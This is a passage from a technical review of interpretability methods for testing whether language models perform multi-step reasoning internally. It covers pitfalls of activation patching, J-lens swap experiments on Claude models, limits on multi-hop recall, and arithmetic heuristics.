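Testing on new cases is a better safeguard if they differ enough from the training cases. In the main Pythia experiment, the test sentences were new but reused names from training. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names for training and testing, even the complex map failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model, though it still scored 100% on the trained one, where a rotation also did reasonably well. But the score of over 80% on the random equality network was measured on new inputs, so an ordinary train-test split would not have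 revealed the problem. Researchers should therefore also fit the same kind of map to a copy of the network with random weights and report both scores.

### Several explanations for one network

Restricting the map still doesn't guarantee a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network small enough to check almost exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

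The researchers first looked for circuits that give the right outputs with the rest of the network removed, and found 85. They then tried to read each circuit as a series of logic gates. An average of 535.8 different readings fitted each circuit's activations, 45,543 in total. They also started with two algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' variables with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. They found 159 such alignments, including some for each algorithm.

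As the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings went from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding gates beyond four did not reduce it significantly further. More than one explanation remained even when only the simplest were kept.

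These counts are less damaging than they look, because they include disagreements about where in the network a step happens. The 159 alignments involve only two algorithms, so many of them assign the same steps to different neurons. Méloux and colleagues ask whether an explanation has to be unique, and note that one may be good enough if it lets us predict and control behaviour. Similarly, physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that make the same predictions but involve different underlying entities.

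A test of reasoning needs the surviving explanations to agree on the intermediate values. It hardly matters if good accounts of the spider prompt put "spider" in different neurons, as long as they all include it. But it is a serious problem if one account of the bracket problem includes 21, another includes 8 and 34, and both pass every test.

Two 2026 papers extend the question to language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that varying the inputs while keeping the task fixed produces circuits with different parts but interchangeable functions, in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. This kind of multiplicity is harmless. *Explanation Multiplicity* reports a worse kind, in which varying seven defensible choices in the analysis produced circuits that were not interchangeable. The two results may be compatible, since one study varied the inputs and the other varied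 the analyst's decisions.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* adds that alternative sets of neurons are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high. It also reports that zero ablation and resampling gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing examples with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit, and proposes stability guarantees as a remedy. A simpler precaution is to repeat the search with paraphrased prompts and another ablation method, and to claim only the steps that appear every time.

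*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that an interpretation depends on the chosen level of detail, so a circuit always has several interpretations. The useful comparison is between rival interpretations at the same level.

### Directions that create an effect

Sometimes a patch changes the answer through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that turns a number x into three hidden values and then into an output:

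h = (x, 0, x)

output = 2h₂ + h₃

The output is always x, and the signal reaches it only through h₃. The value h₁ changes with the input but does not affect the output. The value h₂ could affect the output, but it is always 0.

Suppose the base input is 1, the source input is 5, and we patch the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The base activation is (1, 0, 1) and the source activation is (5, 0, 5). The patch splits the difference of 4 in h₁ equally between h₁ and h₂, so the patched activation is (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which is what a successful patch should give. But the patch produced it by using variation in h₁, which has no effect on the output, to activate the normally inactive pathway through h₂.

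They found a similar case in GPT-2 small, using the sentences about John and Mary. They used DAS to find one direction for the order of the names in the hidden neurons of a feed-forward network that earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and another in the residual stream just after that network. The effect in the table is the percentage reduction in the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. An effect above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

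| What they patched | Feed-forward neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the feed-forward network, the "disconnected part" of a direction is the part that the output matrix maps to zero. This matrix maps 3,072 numbers to 768, so it must lose at least 2,304 dimensions. Every direction in the residual stream can affect some later component, so there Makelov and colleagues removed the part that three important attention heads do not read. The residual stream direction still worked without its disconnected part, but the feed-forward direction mostly didn't. They also found an even stronger direction after replacing the feed-forward network's weights with random ones, so the search could succeed in that layer regardless of what it had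 learned.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this check would also reject a correct direction. In the toy network, raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so even the h₃ direction has a disconnected part. When they removed that part, the patch gave 1.8 instead of 5. But the direction that remains is shorter than length 1. Rescaling it to length 1 makes the patch give 5 again, and the patch along the misleading direction also gives 5. The toy network has only one output, so it is too simple to settle whether the check works.

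Wu and colleagues' objection to the GPT-2 evidence is more serious. The feed-forward direction had an IIA of only 4.2%, against 74.8% for the residual stream direction, and they regard that as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components contribute to the answer in GPT-2, so one component can matter without changing the answer on its own. The model's average logit difference is about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 for the right name. Reducing that difference by 46.7% leaves odds of about 6.5 to 1, a large change that rarely affects accuracy.

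Makelov and colleagues also reported the effect for facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Wu and colleagues reply that this experiment trained and tested the direction on the same pair of facts, so training could have produced a direction that merely returns the source's answer. That criticism doesn't apply to the name experiment, which used new names and sentence templates for testing.

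Wu and colleagues also reject the word "illusion" and consider the phenomenon a fact about the geometry of representations. Makelov and colleagues concede that the layer might contain two real signals that cancel out, but they find this unlikely, partly because of the result with random weights. When testing whether a model reasons, the label matters less than what happens in an ordinary run, where a signal that the rest of the activation cancels doesn't help to produce the answer.

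Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, connect this dispute to a more general problem, which is that patching a learned direction often has a larger effect than patching the whole activation that contains it. They prove that for small changes, the effects of an activation's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. So if patching the whole activation moves a score by 4 and patching one direction moves it by 12, patching the rest must move it by −8. A direction with a larger effect doesn't necessarily isolate the variable better than one with a smaller effect.

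They trace most of the excess to the usual DAS training objective, which keeps rewarding a higher probability for the target answer. In a test on movie reviews with the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, intervening on the learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole input did. When they instead trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models. With ordinary DAS, they also found effects inside the network in places where patching the whole activation had no significant effect.

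Patching the whole activation at the same place is a useful reference because it involves no training, but it needs a suitable source. For the bracket problem, (3 + 10) × 5 + 1 is unsuitable because copying everything from it should give 66, while the hypothesis about the bracket sum predicts 33. With (3 + 10) × 2 + 7 as the source, both predictions are 33, and the researcher can check whether the learned direction has a larger effect than the whole activation.

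### Activations the model never produces

In the toy network, h₂ is 0 for every input, so the patched activation (3, 2, 1) could never arise in a normal run. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common intervention methods often push activations outside their natural range. Some of these shifts are harmless because they don't affect what the later layers do. Others activate hidden pathways, so the model's response is poor evidence of how it normally computes.

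A test of an intermediate value almost always carries this risk. If a researcher sets the bracket sum to 13 while the same activation still contains 4 and 17, the edited activation matches no real problem. The model might still answer 33 despite the inconsistency, or it might produce nonsense even though it normally uses the sum. Unnatural activations can therefore lead a test to reject a true hypothesis as well as support a false one.

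Grant and colleagues modify a training loss so that patched activations stay closer to natural ones, which makes harmful shifts less likely but doesn't rule them out. Researchers can also measure how far each patched activation lies from the nearest natural one and compare that with the usual distance between natural activations. Control pairs with equal bracket sums are also useful. If swapping one 21 for another often breaks the answer, a failed swap of 21 for 13 isn't good evidence against the hypothesis.

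### Effects that later layers repair

Whole attention layers, as well as single heads, can act as backups that hide the effect of an ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes language models in which removing one attention layer causes another to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might make it robust to damage.

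Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for single attention heads. They separated a head's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to the score of the correct token, from the total change in that score after ablation:

self-repair = change in score − change in direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the score. If removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

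Researchers found self-repair, in which later layers compensate for a removed attention head, in models of several families and sizes. The repair was incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next, and in some cases the model did better without the head. No fixed correction can therefore account for self-repair, and a claim such as "later layers restore 70%" would not hold for heads in general.

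Part of the repair involves no backup component at all. Before the final scores, the model divides the residual stream vector by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the division leaves everything else larger. If S and S′ are the scaling factors before and after ablation of a head in the last layer, and nothing else reacts, then

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

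With an original score of 15, a ratio of 1.02 and a head that contributed 0.5, the score changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale hides more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for around 30% of self-repair. The choice of ablation also matters. For one head in a small Pythia model, on the tokens where it contributed most, the ratio was above 1 in 91% of cases with resample ablation and in every case with zero ablation.

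After a weak ablation result, researchers should measure the component's direct effect, repeat the ablation with later components frozen at their original values, and remove suspected backups together. Freezing also blocks any legitimate effect that passes through the later components, so researchers should report the results both with and without it.

### Failures and controls

| Failure | Symptoms | Controls |
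|---|---|---|
| The alignment map does the computation | High IIA on an untrained network or for every rival hypothesis; IIA above the model's own accuracy | Start with a rotation; test on names or numbers absent from the map's training; fit the same map to a network with random weights |
| Several explanations fit | The circuit changes with paraphrased prompts or a different ablation method | Repeat the search under those changes; claim only the steps that recur; add inputs on which the rivals predict different answers |
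| The patch uses a dormant pathway | A learned direction has a larger effect than the whole activation; the effect shrinks without the disconnected part | Patch the whole activation at the same place; repeat the test in the residual stream; train the direction to match the network's own effect |
| The patched activation is unnatural | It lies far from all normal activations; swaps that keep the variable's value still break the answer | Measure the distance to natural activations; use a smaller change; penalise unnatural activations when training the map |
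| Later layers repair the damage | Ablation has little effect although the component's direct effect is large | Report both effects; freeze later components; ablate suspected backups together |

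## Multi-step reasoning in a single forward pass

Early tests of two-hop questions like the one about the spider gave mixed results. In 2024, Yang and colleagues studied the activations of open models on prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They found good evidence that the models often recalled the unstated intermediate answer, here Stevie Wonder, but weaker evidence that they then used it. Biran and colleagues offered an explanation the same year in *Hopping Too Late*. They argued that the models worked out the intermediate answer but began the second step too late to finish it in the remaining layers.

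In 2025, researchers at Anthropic drew an attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku on a prompt about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. One route through the graph ran from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin", and another went straight from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model output "Sacramento". The model therefore used Texas as an intermediate step on this prompt, even though it also had a shortcut, but one prompt can't show how common this is.

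### Swapping the unspoken intermediate

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a larger test with 50 two-hop prompts. For each prompt, Gurnee and colleagues randomly chose a replacement for the intermediate from the same category, such as one country for another, and swapped their J-lens directions at every token position. A swap counted as a success only if the answer that fits the replacement became the model's first choice. This happened in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

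These rates are too high to be due to chance. If the intermediate changes from France to Japan, the model has to pick "Tokyo" from a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, and merely damaging the activations would not make it do that. The difference between Haiku and the larger models is less certain, because with 50 prompts each figure has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

A swap could still succeed without a second lookup. If the vector for "spider" contains a little of the vector for "8", and the vector for "ant" a little of "6", exchanging the animals would also exchange the answers. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped either the intermediates or the answers over different ranges of layers in Sonnet 4.5. If the intermediates worked only through a hidden trace of the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. Instead, the intermediate swap took effect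 earlier, by a median of about 17%. The comparison covers only trials in which the swap succeeded, so it doesn't explain why the others failed.

They then used 90 prompts to test whether J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. For each intermediate, they built a probe without the J-lens. For China, for example, they averaged the activations over prompts that point to China through different clues and ask different things about it, then subtracted the average for all the intermediates. They split each probe direction into a J-space part, made of 25 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for only 10–15% of the probe's variance.

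| What the researchers swapped | Share of trials with the predicted answer |
|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors for the two words | 60% |
| The J-space part of the probe | 61% |
| The remainder of the probe | 28% |
| The remainder, with J-space held fixed | 6% |

For the last row, they held the intermediate's J-space coordinates at their values from the unmodified run. The fall from 28% to 6% suggests that the remainder works mostly by causing later layers to write the new concept into J-space.

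This result partly follows from how the J-lens works. The lens picks out directions that tend to change what a model says, so the rest of the probe should generally affect outputs less. But a successful swap has to change the input to a lookup so that it returns "6", not just make the model say "ant", and the J-lens is not built to select directions that do this. The experiment does not show what the other 85–90% of the probe does.

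### Arithmetic, rhymes and choices

Gurnee and colleagues followed a longer calculation in Opus 4.5, on the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". The J-lens shows none of 21, 42 and 49 in the first third of the layers. All three then rise in its ranking together until they separate about 71% of the way through the model. The bracket sum, 21, reaches the top first. The product, 42, follows about 8% of the model's depth later, and the answer, 49, reaches the top only in the final layers.

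A model that multiplied out the bracket would not need to compute 21, so this order suggests that the model works outwards from the brackets. It is also evidence against the model recalling the answer to the whole expression. Activation patching confirmed that the values affected the answer at the same depths where the lens showed them. However, 49 starts to climb before 21 has reached the top, which doesn't fit a strict sequence. The model may make a rough estimate of the answer in parallel with the exact steps, or the lens may be responding to numbers in general at that stage.

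Intermediate values can also appear while a model is writing about something else. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through the word "crookedly", the readout went from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven" over successive layers, then switched to the next piece of the word. The two tasks may share limited capacity. Dehaene and colleagues describe a further analysis in which holding a concept in mind made the model moderately worse at arithmetic.

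To plan a rhyme, a model must use a word before writing it. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model continued "Prepared to face the coming fight". The lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the model wrote "morning light" instead of "coming fight". The change from "coming" to "morning" shows that the model chose the preceding word to suit a noun it had not yet written, because the swap involved neither "coming" nor "morning".

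In another prompt, the model read a history of choices between two options, ending in A, learned that the latest outcome had made it happy or sad, and had to decide whether to repeat the choice or switch. At the end of the prompt, the lens showed words like "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. Swapping these words between the versions reversed the choice in both directions. Only the appropriate strategy was strong in the lens, although the prompt named both and the lens could have picked them up from the text.

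In one example, the model was asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small". The readout included the English words "big" and "bigger". Swapping these for "long" and "longer" changed the answer from the Chinese word for "big" to the Chinese word for "long". The model's intermediate representation was apparently not tied to the language of the answer.

### Flexible and automatic tasks

The swap from "Spanish" to "French" did not stop Sonnet 4.5 from continuing a passage in Spanish, but it had a large effect on other tasks. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model eight passages whose language was clear but unstated, and asked four kinds of question about each. They always made the swap at the tokens of the question.

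| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | Yes | Yes |

The table shows one of the eight passages, with a French sentence inserted for the last task. Across all eight passages, the model's answers followed the swap on essentially every trial of the first two tasks and hardly ever on the other two, although the name of the language appeared in the readouts about equally often in all four tasks. The passage remained available, so the model could have used its Spanish words to continue in Spanish. However, the model did not use those words to name the language, although they were just as available for that task.

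A second experiment tested line length, which the J-lens often doesn't show. Language models track the length of a line of text to predict where it breaks. When the model only had to continue a passage with lines of a fixed width, number words were absent from the readouts, and replacing any counts in the forties with counts in the sixties didn't move the line break. When it had to state the length, numbers appeared at twenty positions in the prompt, and the same replacement changed its answer from 46 to 65. When it had to give only the first letter of the number, the replacement changed its answer from F to S. This last task involves a small piece of multi-step reasoning, since the model has to find the count and then spell it. The results were similar across eleven passages.

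Gurnee and colleagues call the tasks that J-space swaps leave alone "automatic". They also suggest that automatic processing could be defined as processing that doesn't depend on J-space. Automatic tasks would then bypass J-space by definition, and the informative finding is that the boundary between automatic and other tasks falls roughly where a person might have put it. This matters for tests of reasoning because a model can use the same fact through different routes on different tasks, so a swap that has no effect on a practised task like continuing text doesn't show that the fact plays no part in it.

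### Removing the contents of J-space

To find out more generally what depends on J-space, Gurnee and colleagues removed the activation's components along the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token position. They kept the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens to avoid blocking an answer it was about to give. The light, medium and heavy versions of this ablation covered different ranges of layers.

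Sonnet 4.5 nearly always answered the 50 two-hop prompts correctly before ablation, but heavy ablation reduced its accuracy almost to zero. Its predictions on ordinary text changed much less, and those that did change often depended on something the model had inferred from context. For example, the model no longer used a botanist's nationality when it continued a passage about a species name.

The researchers compared fourteen tasks, some of them standard tests and others made for the study. Heavy ablation barely affected performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification, grammar judgements, picking the odd one out, and finding an answer in a passage. But performance fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5 on analogies, translation, summaries, trivia questions, decoding a simple cipher, and writing sonnets. On school maths problems, performance dropped much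 less when the model could write out its steps.

Some of this pattern may reflect the format of the answers. In all the tasks where performance held up, the model chose among a few options or copied words from the prompt, whereas in those where performance fell, it had to produce its own words. Removing vectors that help a model produce words could damage open-ended answers however many steps they require. Trivia questions fit this explanation, because many require only one fact. But predicting ordinary text is also open-ended, and performance on it mostly held up. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, states that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". The ablation results support a narrower claim, that answering two-hop questions immediately depends heavily on J-space. A fairer test of the broader claim would give one-step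 and two-step questions the same answer format.

### Nanda's assessment and the replications

Neel Nanda, who reviewed the work at Anthropic's invitation, looked for simpler explanations of the two-hop swaps. One is that the model takes no second step. Suppose the vector for "Paris" is roughly the vector for "France" plus a general direction for "capital city". A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne could then find "Frenchness" and "capital city" in parallel and add them together. A related explanation is that the vectors for "France" and "Paris" point in similar directions, so swapping one partly swaps the other.

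Nanda considers both unlikely in Claude because of the timing control. Under either explanation, swapping France and swapping Paris should work about equally well at the same depth. But in the layers between the two steps, swapping the intermediate worked much better. Nanda also sees no good alternative explanation for the rhyme or for the choice between repeating and switching. The arithmetic patching check impressed Nanda because its directions came from average differences in activations, so the order of the steps isn't an artefact of the J-lens. Nanda cautions that the researchers sampled only some layers, which may make the boundaries between steps look sharper than they are.

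Nanda is less sure of the multilingual result. An English word and its Chinese translation may have similar vectors, and English tokens may score higher in a readout because they are more common.

Nanda's group had an early draft and tried to repeat the work on Qwen 3.6 27B. Nanda reports that the core claims held up. Swaps had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported thinking about, and the group had moderate success in getting it to hold a concept in mind. The two-hop result was worse, since swapping the intermediate had some effect but swapping the answer always had more. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and included pairs like France and Paris. Even if that is right, the control that rules out the simpler explanations for Claude does not rule them out for Qwen. The poetry and arithmetic tests also failed.

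The Chinese tokens for "what does this mean" that appeared in readouts on ambiguous sentences also seem to affect Qwen's answers. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", Qwen normally explains the pun. When the researchers pushed its activations away from these tokens, it praised the nutritional value of eggs instead. If the finding holds, the lens can show what a model is about to work out as well as what it has worked out. The evidence is preliminary because the researchers chose prompts on which the tokens were prominent, and removing the tokens without pushing in the opposite direction had little effect.

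The article *J-Space* (2026) repeats the reading part of the spider example on a much smaller model, Google's Gemma 3 4B. With the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", "spiders" ranks first in layers 22 to 24 of 34, and words such as "legs" and "claws" replace it at layer 25. The logit lens doesn't show "spider" until after layer 26. The result agrees with the findings on Claude, but without a swap it shows only that the word is readable.

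### What the failed swaps leave unexplained

Swaps succeeded on 70% of the trials with Sonnet and Opus and on 54% with Haiku. These rates all fall between the thresholds suggested earlier for the bracket problem, where 80% success counts as support for a general procedure and 20% as refutation.

The failures have at least four possible causes, which have different implications for whether the model reasons. The model may have used a shortcut, as Claude 3.5 Haiku could have done with Dallas and Austin. It may instead have used the intermediate, but in a form that the J-lens vector matches poorly. Nanda expects such errors to matter more when researchers change activations than when they only read them, because the change also adds the vector's errors to the activations. The swap may have partly worked, raising "6" to second place behind "8", which the scoring counts as a failure. Or the model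 may not know the relevant fact about the replacement, which the researchers chose at random.

Failed swaps of countries, months, animals and number words went with weak readouts, but weak readouts may not be the explanation here. Those prompts named the concept outright ("the capital of France is"), whereas in a two-hop question the model has to infer it.

Further tests could separate these causes. Asking the model directly about each replacement would show whether it can recall the fact. If shortcuts cause the failures, the failures should cluster on questions whose first term and answer often occur together in text, and a better direction for the intermediate would not help. If poor vectors cause them, a direction found by distributed alignment search should succeed where the J-lens vector fails. Until someone runs these tests, we can't conclude that Claude reasons on 70% of two-hop questions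 and takes shortcuts on the rest. The 70% is closer to a minimum for how often the intermediate affects the answer on these prompts.

### How many steps fit

These experiments mostly used questions the models could already answer. Ryan Greenblatt tested models on questions that use numbers to link unrelated facts, and found that accuracy falls quickly as the chain gets longer. A three-hop question might ask for the state flower of the Nth US state to join the union, where N is a poet's age at death. From two hops to three, accuracy fell from 60% to 34% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 31% to 7% for Claude Opus 4 and from 9.7% to 3.9% for GPT-4. On four-hop questions, every model tested was at or near chance.

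If a model had a 60% chance of making each link between facts, it would get 60% of two-hop questions right and 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of three-hop ones, which is close to Gemini's score. It would get about 22% of four-hop questions right, but Gemini scored lower. The calculation is rough because questions of different lengths use different facts, but it suggests that something besides accumulated error stops the model after three hops.

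The obstacle seems to be retrieving facts from memory. Greenblatt also gave Claude Opus 4.5 tables in the prompt listing the possible answers at each step, so the model only had to match text. With the problem and tables repeated, it answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. A single forward pass can therefore perform four dependent lookups when the facts are in the prompt.

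### Why knowing both facts is not enough

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation based on where a network stores its facts. They invented 2,000 entities and 200 relations, linked them in 40,000 single facts, and trained an eight-layer transformer on all 40,000. They also trained it on 273,600 two-hop facts built from only 95% of the single facts, so the network never saw the other 5%, the reserved facts, as part of a chain.

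After long training, the network perfectly answered questions that combined the ordinary facts in new ways. Later still, it learned to answer questions in which the first fact was reserved. When the second fact was reserved, its accuracy stayed near chance however long training continued, although it had learned that fact.

To see why, Zhang and colleagues examined how the network represented the intermediate entity, which the logit lens showed at layer 5. They replaced the layer 5 activation with one for the same entity from a different single fact, and checked whether the network still answered correctly. Early in training it usually didn't, which means the network represented the same entity differently in different contexts. As these replacements began to work, accuracy on new combinations rose too. Replacements taken from the reserved facts began to work later, at about the time the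 network learned to use those facts as a first step.

The second step failed for a different reason. When the network answers a single-fact question, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only convert it into an output. Zhang and colleagues showed this by fitting a linear map from layer 5 to the last layer, which was nearly perfect for single facts and much worse for two-hop questions. In a two-hop question, the intermediate answer doesn't appear until layer 5, so the upper layers have to do the second lookup. They can do this only for facts that were used as the second step during training. A network can therefore answer correctly that spiders have eight legs and still be unable to use that fact when "spider" is the intermediate answer.

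This differs slightly from the explanation in *Hopping Too Late*. A deeper network should fix the failure if the second step merely runs out of layers, but extra depth would not be enough if the remaining layers lack the fact. Zhang and colleagues tried two ways to supply the missing fact. Training the upper layers on the reserved facts, with activations as input instead of words, substantially improved the failing cases. So did a looped design, in which the top four layers reuse the weights of the bottom four, making the lower layers' facts available again after the first step. With the loop, accuracy reached 97% when only the second fact was reserved and 84% when both were. On real facts in ordinary English, the same network scored 79% and 66%, respectively.

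The account could also explain two earlier results. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, models failed to join two invented facts but could join an invented fact to a real one. For example, an invented fact about the favourite programming language of somebody called Kevin would naturally come first in a chain, followed by a real fact about the language, which could have appeared many times in training as a second step. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues found that models joined facts far better through countries than through years. This may have a similar cause, since ordinary text probably gives models much more practice at inferring a country and then using it. Both explanations are guesses, because nobody can list the chains in a large model's training data, and an eight-layer network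 trained only on symbols may store facts differently from a large model.

### Measurements of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reportedly used the looped design in part of GPT-6 Astra. Subramani estimates that without a chain of thought, Astra can handle at most roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for GPT-5.6 Sol. For one prompt, the models had to name the most famous physicist whose first name starts with the same three letters as the grain used to make sake. Astra was right in all 20 attempts and Sol in none. When the prompt described Japan by its flag instead of naming sake, Astra was still right every time, and Sol once. Neither model could decode a message in an unfamiliar cipher from one example.

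Subramani suspects that looping gives the model several chances to retrieve facts stored in early layers, the benefit Zhang and colleagues found in small networks. This would explain how Astra gained so many steps with a total depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's. But Astra differs from Sol in other ways, and Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, still treats accounts of Astra's architecture as rumours. A direct test would compare two models that differ only in the loop.

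Researchers can also measure hidden reasoning by how long the same problems take people. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and their co-authors gave 14 models 43 sets of tasks and prevented them from writing any reasoning before the answer. For each model, they estimated how long people take on tasks that the model solves half the time. This was about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5, and the figure for frontier models had doubled roughly every year since 2019. They projected that it would reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 by 2030.

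Astra has passed the first projection and may have reached the second. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the time horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, within a range of 8 minutes to an hour. The range is wide because Astra solves nearly everything in the test set. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes on mathematics alone. Some of the largest gains were on tasks that need steps in sequence, such as chained lookups and puzzles.

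These times are hard to convert into steps. Some of the tasks test factual recall, and many of the human times are estimates by Claude Opus 4.7. Subramani points out that a person who knew the relevant facts would need less than two minutes to answer the multi-hop questions that Astra misses. A model with a time horizon of half an hour can therefore fail a two-minute problem if every step depends on the one before. Much of the half hour a person takes on a maths problem may be spent on work that a network can do in parallel.

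## Telling a general procedure from a set of shortcuts

A model can compute the right intermediate results using only a collection of narrow rules. Suppose a network adds 36 and 59 and computes the last digit of the answer, 5, partway through. It may have one component that adds any two digits, or a separate component for every pair of numbers in its training data. Replacing the 5 with another digit in one problem would give the same result either way. The working definition of reasoning requires a procedure to work on new cases, so researchers also have to find out what range of cases it handles.

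### Tests of generality

Testing on held-out combinations rules out recall of whole problems, but the new combinations usually come from the same range as the old ones. In Darade and Thorat's digit task, for instance, a model could have passed this test with a set of rules that each covered part of the range of numbers and bases.

Another test renames the symbols. A procedure that depends only on the form of an argument should work as well on invented words as on "cat" and "mammal". A harder version reverses the symbols' roles, so words that always came first in training now come second. A model that relies on the learned association then gives a specific wrong answer, which is easier to interpret than a general drop in accuracy.

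Longer problems help distinguish a general procedure from shortcuts, because a rule for adding digits works on numbers of any length, whereas a table of two-digit sums does not. But a model that fails on a longer problem might be applying the right rule and running out of layers. To make this less likely, researchers can let the model write out its steps, or lengthen the problem without making its steps depend on one another.

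These tests all measure the model's answers. A researcher can test whether the model uses one component for every kind of problem by ablating it and checking whether accuracy falls on all problems or only on one kind. The researcher can also copy the component's activation between two problems that share a structure but no words.

### Arithmetic

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studies how four open models (Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J and two sizes of Llama 3) answer short prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Activation patching on Llama 3 8B showed that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where feed-forward networks in the second half of the model build up the answer. About 200 neurons in each of those layers, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance.

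Most of these neurons responded to a simple numerical pattern. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to a property of one input, such as the first number being even. Nikankin and colleagues could sort 91% of the important neurons into types like these. No single neuron picks out the answer, but their contributions add up. For 226 − 68, the range neuron favours 31 numbers. If another neuron favoured results ending in 8, the two together would favour 158, 168 and 178, and a third that favoured numbers with a remainder of 2 after division by 3 would leave 158 ahead. (The last two neurons are invented for illustration.)

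To test whether the neurons mattered, the researchers removed all the neurons of one type. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95% on prompts that fitted the type, and by less on other prompts. They then chose neurons for each prompt from every type that applied to it. Removing 25 of these per layer in Pythia brought accuracy close to zero, while removing the same number at random reduced it much less.

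Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised sums. Llama 3 8B's mistakes support this conclusion. Problems it got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than problems it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support. A correct algorithm would not fail in this way, with many small contributions adding up to too little. About 45% of the important neurons for each operator were specific to that operator.

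The description depends partly on the categories the researchers looked for. They counted a neuron as an instance of a heuristic if its activity overlapped enough with a pattern they had defined, so a neuron in a more regular scheme could still match one of their types. These models also read 226 as a single token, which makes the school method of lining up digits less natural, and a model that reads one digit at a time might add differently.

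In the 2025 study where they traced the Dallas prompt, Anthropic's researchers also examined addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and there the parts fit together more neatly. For 36 + 59, the attribution graph showed two parallel paths. The first estimates the sum by treating 59 as roughly 60, which gives a result near 92, say between 88 and 97. The second uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Only one number from 88 to 97 ends in 5, so the model answers 95.

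This method never carries a one, but it is more general than the word "heuristic" suggests. Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one with a given last digit, so the method always works if the rough estimate is good enough. If the estimate is too far off, the answer is wrong by ten. The 100 ordered pairs of last digits cover all 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers. The researchers also found the last-digit features active in problems that looked very different, including one where the model had to predict the year of a journal volume from its number.

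### Training that produces a rule

Researchers who train a network themselves can watch a rule replace memorised answers. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an eight-layer transformer on the same mix of invented single facts and two-hop facts that Zhang and colleagues later used. After 14,000 training steps, the network got over 99% of its training examples right, but no more than 9.2% of new combinations. When they continued training for about fifty times as long, accuracy on new combinations rose to almost 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

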